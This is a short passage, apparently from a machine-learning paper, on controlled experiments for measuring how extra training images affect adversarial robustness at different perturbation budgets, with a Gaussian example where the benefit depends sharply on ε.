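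Isolating the effect of the extra images requires two networks with the same architecture, training budget and computation, each stopped at its best point on the same validation images. Testing both at several budgets would show whether the extra images help along the whole curve or mainly near the training budget, where most of these experiments were run. In the Gaussian example, the benefit depends heavily on the budget. Going from 10 examples to 100 changes the error by less than half a percentage point at ε = 0.5 and by about 92 points at ε = 0.75.
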